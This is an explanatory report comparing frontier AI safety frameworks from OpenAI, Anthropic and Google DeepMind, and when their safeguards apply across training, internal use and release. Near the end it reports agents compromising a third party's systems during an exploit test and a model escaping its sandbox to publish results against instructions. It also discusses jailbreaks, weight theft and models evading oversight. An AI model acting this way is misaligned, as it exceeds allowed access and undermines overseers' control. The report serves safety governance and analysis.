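# Safeguards during training and at release under capability-threshold safety frameworks for frontier AI

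## Background: how a frontier model is made and what a safety framework does

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which an AI developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some safeguards apply during training or while only the company's staff use the model, and others apply only once outsiders have access. The timing matters because a model can stay inside the company for months before release, and it may be running code on the company's machines for much of that time.

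### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. For security purposes, having the weights amounts to having the model, because someone who copies them and has suitable chips can run it without the developer's filters or logs and can train away its refusals.

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects and filters an enormous amount of text, images and other data, and the network learns patterns from it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI put the figure for Astra, its September 2026 model, at more than 100,000 chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but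 has not been trained as an assistant. At this stage, the model is accessible only to researchers and engineers with access to the computing cluster, and to anyone who breaks into it. The model has almost no access to other systems because nobody has yet connected its output to a tool.

Training software periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints protect the developer against hardware failures and let it test the model before training ends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to selecting a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts point to severe risk before release. But a checkpoint is also a complete model that someone could steal. Under plans from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, staff get only temporary access to weights, more than one person must authorise that access, and researchers'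 ordinary tools work without touching the weights directly.

Post-training then makes the base model useful. Some of it consists of training the model to imitate good examples. The most relevant part here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. The reward can come from human ratings for conversation, or from a program that checks the answer for mathematics or programming. A model learning to fix software has to run software, so developers give it a command line and other tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach.

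In these training environments, a model's output first has effects outside the model, and the environments are only partly isolated. Describing its own in August 2026, OpenAI said that it cut off the internet for some tasks, had let models fetch software packages through an internally hosted service called Artifactory, and for a fraction of samples let them delegate work to other agents (models that plan and use tools to carry out a task). Package access and delegation make sense for teaching a model to program, but they also connect the sandbox to things outside it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named frontier RL runs and internal deployments as the workloads the company had considered riskiest, because they can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

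Developers test a model while they are training it, often using a version with weaker safeguards than the one customers later get. OpenAI commits to measuring dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. A few outsiders may also get access at this stage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment for which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a cyber test, the model typically gets attack tools and a target, so the test environment must be secure against the same hacking skills that the test measures.

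Once a version works well enough, the company's own people start to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This period can last months. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Few people use the model at this stage, but it may have wider access than it will ever have again. An internal coding agent can work on the developer's own software, including the software that trains its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists permissions that outsiders would want to know about, such as shipping code to live systems, reading customer data unsupervised, altering model weights and using the chip clusters. The list is not evidence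 that any company grants all of these permissions.

Models are hard to inspect during internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that when a system can call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single filter or periodic audit captures the combined risk. The public knows little about what companies do in this phase, and some of these models are never released.

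For release, the developer builds the model into a product with an interface, content filters and connections to other services. Outside users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The model can then access whatever its users connect to it, from a web browser to a company's code. A developer can also release a model in stages. Under trusted access, it gives verified users, such as security researchers, capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. The developer usually keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can tighten the filters or withdraw the model after release. It loses both options if it publishes the weights for download.

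### If a model can do X

The frameworks use conditional commitments. Once a model has capability X, its developer must have risk mitigations Y working. If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release, or development itself, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described this general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

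His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "tripwire" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither safeguard is much use without the other. Training a model to refuse is not enough by itself, because users can often "jailbreak" it, or talk it out of its refusals. Even if nobody could jailbreak the model, anyone who stole the weights could undo the refusal training. A developer that can meet neither condition should not keep such a model, which in practice means stopping development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

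This approach is attractive partly because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect them never can sign the same commitment, since the sceptics expect to have to do little more than run the tests. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on those tests. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, so Karnofsky proposes giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can from it. The tests are also generally easier than the real task, so a model that succeeds at them may still fall short of the tripwire. He suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once the results suggest that the model is fairly near the tripwire, rather than once it has clearly reached it.

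The frameworks of the three main developers have five parts. An invented company, Alder, illustrates them. Alder worries that someone could use its model to shut down a town's water supply, so its *risk domain* is attacks on water systems. It sets a *capability threshold*, which the model crosses if it can take over the pumps of a typical water plant from an ordinary internet connection without expert guidance. For the *evaluation*, engineers build a replica of a plant's network and give the model twenty attempts. The replica is easier than a real plant, so Alder decides beforehand that five successes will count as crossing the threshold. The *required safeguards* are a filter that blocks work on pump controllers for everyone except verified utility staff, and storage that prevents any single employee from copying the model's weights.

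The model succeeds seven times. This brings in the fifth part, the *body that decides*. A committee of safety staff reads the results and has someone attack the filter, and that person gets past it in an afternoon. The committee recommends holding the release, but Alder's chief executive makes the final decision.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Real frameworks also tend to have more than one threshold in a domain. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

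### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first full example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East promised to publish their own frameworks. They also agreed, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

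Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a safety policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve policies include deployment safeguards and eleven include protection for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The full if-then structure is therefore common but not universal. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4, and the February 2026 rewrite removed what many had read as a promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on these voluntary policies.

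### The cyber vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never meant to allow. Most known vulnerabilities have a fix, and the defender's job is to install it in time. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, since many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program.

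A hardened target is a system with strong, current defences, such as an up-to-date browser or the kernel at the core of an operating system. Attackers usually have to chain several flaws together to compromise such a system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser during expert-led testing. When the browser opened a web page file, the exploits broke out of its sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

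The sandbox in that example protects a computer from a web page, while the sandbox around an RL run protects the developer's network from the model. Though engineered differently, both depend on software without exploitable flaws, so a model that is good at escaping from one kind is a reason to doubt the other. Cyber capability is unusual among the risk domains in that it can undermine the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's framework noted that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

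### Misuse and misaligned action

Alder's safeguards all assumed that harm would come from misuse, in which someone uses the model for a malicious purpose. Another risk is misaligned action, a harmful or unauthorised act by the model that no user asked for. This would have happened if the replica water plant had had a forgotten internet connection and the model, during its twenty attempts, had found a real plant and taken over its pumps. Alder's filter would have been irrelevant because no customer would have been involved.

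OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and misaligned models. To address malicious users, a developer can try to show that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitors catch abusers before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address a misaligned model, it can try to show that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows its instructions, that its overseers would stop it in time, or that the system denies it the channels it would need to do damage. Evidence for one case often does not support the other. Vetting customers does not restrain a model that acts during a training run, and a perfect sandbox does not stop a customer from taking a working exploit from the model's output and using it elsewhere. Monitoring can serve both purposes, but it has to detect malicious intent in users and models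 straying outside their tasks.

Misuse and misaligned action also become possible at different times. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, although a thief with stolen weights or a malicious employee could do so sooner. Misaligned action becomes possible as soon as a model has tools, which generally means during RL. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models and datasets, agents taking an exploit-writing test compromised a third party's systems, which nobody had asked them to target. The model that drove the activity was one of a set of research models that OpenAI said it did not intend to release to the public, so a safeguard that begins at release would never have applied to it.

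## When each duty begins in the three main frameworks

A duty under a safety framework can begin before a training run starts, during training, before the company's own staff and systems start to use the model, or before release. Safeguards become useful at different times. In the invented case of Alder, the locked storage for the weights is useful from the first checkpoint, a sandbox as soon as the model has tools, and the filter on pump controllers only once Alder has customers. Before the run, there is no model to lock away or contain, so Alder can only prepare its safeguards, plan a smaller run or decide not to train.

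Each duty also depends on a test, because the frameworks tie safeguards to capability and a developer that has not tested its model does not know which safeguards the model needs. Suppose a company promises to protect any dangerous model during training, but first tests its models a week before release. It could technically keep that promise and still train a dangerous model without protection. The date of the test therefore matters as much as the date of the safeguard, and the two dates can differ in all three frameworks.

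### OpenAI's table of safeguards

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind with no ready precedent.

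Under OpenAI's basic rule, the High level requires safeguards for deployment, and the Critical level requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's table of safeguard guidelines has a row for each level in each category, and the rows for High vary more than the basic rule suggests.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to "novices", people with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Even during development, it requires security controls such as strict limits on who can access the model and round-the-clock monitoring of its systems.

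In cyber, a model reaches High, roughly, if it can automate attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI requires the same security controls as in biology and the same standard of misuse safeguards for external deployment. It also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", because such a model could endanger OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors. No other category has this duty at High. OpenAI gives no figure for "large-scale", but a trial with a handful of engineers would presumably fall outside the rule, even though a single agent with the wrong permissions could do a lot of damage.

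It is slightly unclear whether High cyber capability alone triggers this duty. OpenAI describes the danger from this capability as arising together with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, which it studies as a separate research category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, concludes that cyber capability "probably" suffices but notes that OpenAI may have meant to require both. The row's wording favours reading cyber capability as sufficient, since it sets no condition about autonomy.

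A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to their position in 2024. At this level, OpenAI requires only the security controls. This is strange, because the most consequential use of a model that speeds up AI research is inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses a tentative wish that internal deployment at this level also triggered misalignment safeguards.

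All three Critical rows require OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them on paper would satisfy this instruction but not the framework as a whole, because OpenAI separately requires that a Critical model have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

OpenAI also does not say whether "further development" means training only this model or includes successors that build on it, or whether staff may keep using a saved checkpoint during the halt. In April 2025 these questions were hypothetical, because the company had no model at Critical and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

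### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Covered models include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent it deploys only internally that substantially advances the frontier of capability. OpenAI must test those agents before using them internally. During training, it tests a checkpoint only if its forecasts call for a test, so the duty to protect a Critical model in development depends on someone having already suspected that the model might become dangerous.

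Staff collect the test results in a Capabilities Report. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed into High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report but does not have to follow the scores. It weighs them with other evidence, including how good the tests are, and can conclude that the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.

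If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff next write a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

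The standard throughout is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI asks staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach, but the framework does not set the scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that safeguards should sufficiently minimise the risk at any level of danger, so the phrase does not indicate how sure the company has to be. The objection seems right, because two reviewers could agree that a filter stops 99 attacks in 100 but disagree about whether this is sufficient, and nothing in the framework would settle the disagreement.

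The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and makes the final decision on whether to deploy. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Above leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Dangers that develop suddenly go through the same group on a fast track.

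OpenAI's leadership may also lower the requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### Anthropic's older design

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) tied to capability thresholds. The last policy to use this design was version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Each level had a Deployment Standard, which governed how staff and customers could use a model, and a Security Standard, which protected the weights from theft. Models started at ASL-2, and crossing a capability threshold moved a model up to the ASL-3 version of one or both standards.

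For instance, Anthropic required both halves of ASL-3 if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company required the security half and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. More dangerous capabilities called for ASL-4, which Anthropic had only sketched. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations, but listed them as a capability that it would keep assessing and might later need to regulate.

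Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one comprehensively assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in Effective Compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Effective Compute increases by a factor of K when a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times as much training computation. For example, doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the training method gives a fourfold increase, which is enough to trigger the assessment. Anthropic planned to track this measure during pretraining, so an assessment could fall due in the middle of a run.

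Anthropic's staff had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the company would act as if the model had crossed it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made that judgement and shared it with the board before deployment.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use stopgaps that gave equal assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model from users or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

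Anthropic would also compare a model still in pretraining, again by Effective Compute, with the model that had already required ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, the company would pause training until it had that security in place. It could then resume training without yet meeting the Deployment Standard.

This was the most definite rule about training in the three companies' frameworks, because it specified a measurement, a comparison and a consequence. But it addressed theft of the model. Anthropic did not make resuming the run depend on whether the training environment could contain the model, which is the problem that cyber capability raises.

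### Anthropic since February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble with the measurements this design relied on. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and made similar reports central to it.

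Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It still has no threshold for cyber capability.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It justifies the split with a collective-action argument that total risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful one stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will determine the pace of development. The rewrite therefore ended the old unconditional rule about pausing training, a change that critics still dispute.

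Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most at the threshold for automated research. It recommends that the industry have security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers not bound by shared safety rules, and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, examine its models for misaligned tendencies, improve its tests of its own safeguards, and publish what it finds. Anthropic could complete all of these substantial tasks and still fall short of its recommendation, and it acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone. The gap is smaller for chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections.

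Anthropic sets deadlines for these plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to build by 1 January 2027 an internal method for getting past the company's filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report ways around the safeguards. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. A goal like this is due on a set date regardless of what Anthropic's models can do by then, whereas an ASL requirement fell due when a model crossed a threshold.

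The other new instrument is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out what its models can do, how it protects against the risks, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

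The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. External review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need.

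Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, without waiting for its next Risk Report, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model already in internal use, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Staff and automated agents may therefore have been using the model for some time before the duty begins, and the duty does not require Anthropic to stop using it. Anthropic must then discuss in its next Risk Report whether the decision to deploy the model internally still seems reasonable.

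In practice, Anthropic appears to do more than this minimum. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment, along with monitoring and sandboxing during training and evaluations. Under the policy, once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic undertakes either to keep to it or to track and report noteworthy departures. A safeguard can therefore become a kind of commitment without appearing in the policy, though the company may abandon it as long as it reports doing so.

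A few actual if-then rules remain in an appendix, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, those past the automated-research threshold. A model can cross that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings two years' worth of progress. If computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

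Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will imminently have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even outside these two situations.

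### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that this was still the newest version listed in late September. The framework's thresholds are called critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies how a model could foreseeably cause severe harm and then the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

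Three of the five critical levels concern misuse: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyber attacks, and an exploratory one for harmful manipulation. The other two concern accelerating machine-learning research and, at a higher level, automating it. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels, where the potential harm is significant but not severe.

Google runs early-warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical level. It gives the model supporting software and extra computation to approximate the systems that others are likely to build with it. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, intended to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they judge that the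 model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also allows Google to respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

Google sets only one fixed point for a full assessment, before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and it may make an exception for low-risk cases, such as access for a few trusted testers. After later rounds of post-training, staff check whether the model has changed enough to need another assessment. According to the glossary, as quoted by Rijo, versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come from the same foundational training run. Google also assesses risk at various checkpoints "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to its own judgement.

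Google divides its safeguards into security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft and tampering, and deployment mitigations, which counter misuse or misaligned behaviour when people or systems use the model. It grades security on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Google recommends a level it calls 2+ for all three misuse thresholds, level 3 for accelerating research and level 4 for automating it. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google may accept a lower level if, for example, it matches the protection on comparable models elsewhere.

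Google makes adequate security a condition of both further development and deployment, so the requirement applies during training once Google has found that a model has reached a critical level. It requires deployment mitigations only before deployment. For misuse thresholds, this means external deployment. For the research thresholds, it also includes "high-risk internal deployment".

Google treats cyber capability purely as a misuse risk, so if a model reached the cyber level and no other, Google could use it throughout the company without any deployment mitigation, as long as the weights were secure enough. It considers background checks and access restrictions adequate for dealing with employees who might misuse such a model. OpenAI, by contrast, requires misalignment safeguards before it uses a High cyber model internally at scale, because it is also worried about what the model might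 do unprompted.

Google addresses that worry through one of its tracked levels, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the misalignment risk, taking high-risk internal deployments into account, and adds safeguards where it finds the risk unacceptable, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model that is very good at breaking into systems might well reach this level too, but Google would have to establish that separately.

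Google requires a safety case for external deployment at any critical level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For internal use, Google requires one only if the model has reached one of the two critical research levels and the deployment is high-risk. Google must then accept the case through its governance process before deploying the model. At the stealth level, a risk assessment is enough.

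Google's definition of the research acceleration level makes it hard to write a safety case before a model's first internal use. A model qualifies if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result, so Google can confirm that a model is at this level only after using it internally. An alert threshold might prompt the company to write the safety case earlier. The automation level avoids the problem because it depends on what a model can do. OpenAI uses both approaches for Critical self-improvement, with a "lagging" indicator based on several months of faster progress and a "leading" one based on the abilities of a research agent.

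Google is less clear than the other two companies about who makes these decisions. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and to legal, compliance and safety reviews with a route for escalation, but names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the tracked levels and stronger security but describes the governance section as thin and notes that much still depends on internal judgement.

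### Before a run starts

None of the three companies has a general rule that it must pass some test before starting a training run. The obvious reason is that a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Instead, the frameworks use forecasts and, in Anthropic's older policy, a limit based on computation.

OpenAI has the broadest forecasting rule. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that have, and it starts work on safeguards when a system seems likely to cross any threshold. However, it gives no method or deadline for the forecast. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes version 2 for hardly mentioning forecasting, whereas the previous version suggested that the company would predict crossings and prepare for them. Anthropic also looks ahead by promising to delay when it "will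 imminently develop" a highly capable model, though only under its conditions about competitors. Google's alert thresholds give warning from one model to the next. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations during ordinary development, before a model reaches any critical level.

Computation is easier to base a rule on than a forecast, because a company knows before a run begins how much it plans to use. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in computation until ASL-3 measures were ready. This limit could restrict a run before it started. Anthropic also committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold before training any model that reached it, which required some prediction of the model's capabilities. Version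 3.4 has neither rule and schedules its Risk Reports by date.

But planned computation is an imperfect guide to capability. Effective Compute includes gains from better algorithms, which show up only in the model's performance. Anthropic also had no measure for improvements from fine-tuning and better use of a finished model, so it added the six-month limit.

Anthropic's first policy shows how difficult this forecasting is. It called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company considered the danger minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale,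 and it replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. If capabilities jump, those forecasts will be least reliable for the training runs that most need safeguards from the start.

Testing during the run can catch what a forecast missed, but it takes time. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment and the resulting decision within about a month. Pretraining lasts weeks or months, so unless the company slowed or paused the run, the model could be considerably more capable by the time the company decided what a checkpoint's results meant.

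The table shows where each company's main duties fall. It includes Anthropic's version 2.2, no longer in force, for comparison.

| Framework | Before a run starts | During training | Before internal deployment | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | No fixed test; preparation of safeguards if OpenAI forecasts a crossing | High: security controls. Critical: halt until OpenAI has specified standards, and sufficient safeguards during development. Checkpoint tests if forecasts justify them | Tests for agents that substantially advance the frontier. High cyber: misalignment safeguards before large-scale use | Tests for every covered model. High in biology and chemistry or in cyber: misuse safeguards |
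| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Optional limit on further training if the last model was just below a threshold | New assessment at 4× Effective Compute or after six months; pause if the model needs ASL-3 security and Anthropic lacks it | Access controls and monitoring for models under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard | All safeguards that the model's thresholds require |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay only for a "highly capable" model and only under the conditions about competitors | The same conditional delay | No general precondition; public analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk from a model already in internal use | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable; continued ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons |
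| Google, version 3.1 | No fixed duty | Adequate security once Google finds that a model has reached a critical level | Critical research levels: safety case before high-risk use. Stealth level: risk assessment. Cyber level: no deployment mitigations | Full assessment of a new frontier model; mitigations and a safety case at any critical level |

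## Why safeguards might be needed before a model is released

Developers have an obvious reason to concentrate their safeguards at release, when a large number of strangers gain access to a model. The argument for starting earlier has four steps:

1. A model can cause severe harm without ever reaching customers, because someone may steal its weights, an insider may misuse it, or it may take harmful actions that nobody asked for.
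2. Some of these harms can occur during training and testing.
3. The safeguards that developers build for customers do not cover research systems.
4. A framework that acts only at release therefore leaves a gap.

### Objections to the argument

A model can be stolen before it is released, because a thief needs only the weights, which exist from the first checkpoint. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and then cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. An insider could also misuse a model more easily than a customer could, because testers often work with versions that rarely refuse, and so would not need a jailbreak.

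The newest concern is what a model might do on its own before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use in which staff told a model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published the results on a public code-sharing site, following the benchmark's general instructions. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. The leak was minor, and other entrants in a public contest copied the method. After this and similar failures, OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it only after building new tests and monitoring.

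None of this comes close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Even the Hugging Face incident caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. But the damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to get a better test score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital. The claim about severe harm extrapolates from smaller harms, but this is reasonable because the same skills would work against more important targets.

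For much of training, models are weaker than finished ones and developers contain them better. An early checkpoint is worse at nearly everything, a base model has no tools, and a research sandbox is usually more restrictive than the computer a customer might let an agent use. By the end of RL, however, a model is about as capable as the version customers will get, and tests may draw out more capability than customers will see. In its July tests, OpenAI let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow, to measure the most they could achieve. Arnold and Llerena expect that developers' internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. Containment is also less reliable for models that are very good at finding software flaws, because they are the most likely to find one in their sandbox.

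Few dispute that customer safeguards do not cover research. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack them, and developers deliberately remove some for tests so that refusals and filters do not hide the ability being measured.

The more serious objection is that extending safeguards to research slows it down, including research on safety. After the July incident, OpenAI paused RL on its upcoming models for two weeks, and many workloads stayed paused for longer. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so the controls had evidently delayed some of that work too. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. After discovering its own incidents in July, it stopped all its cyber tests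 for a while, so it could not measure the capability it was worried about.

These burdens are substantial, but some of them came from adding controls in a hurry after something had gone wrong. Monitoring also need not spoil a test, because a monitor that only observes does not restrict what the model can do. The objection is a good reason to put the heaviest controls on the riskiest runs, such as those that give a capable model tools and weaken its refusals, but a much weaker reason to leave those runs unmonitored.

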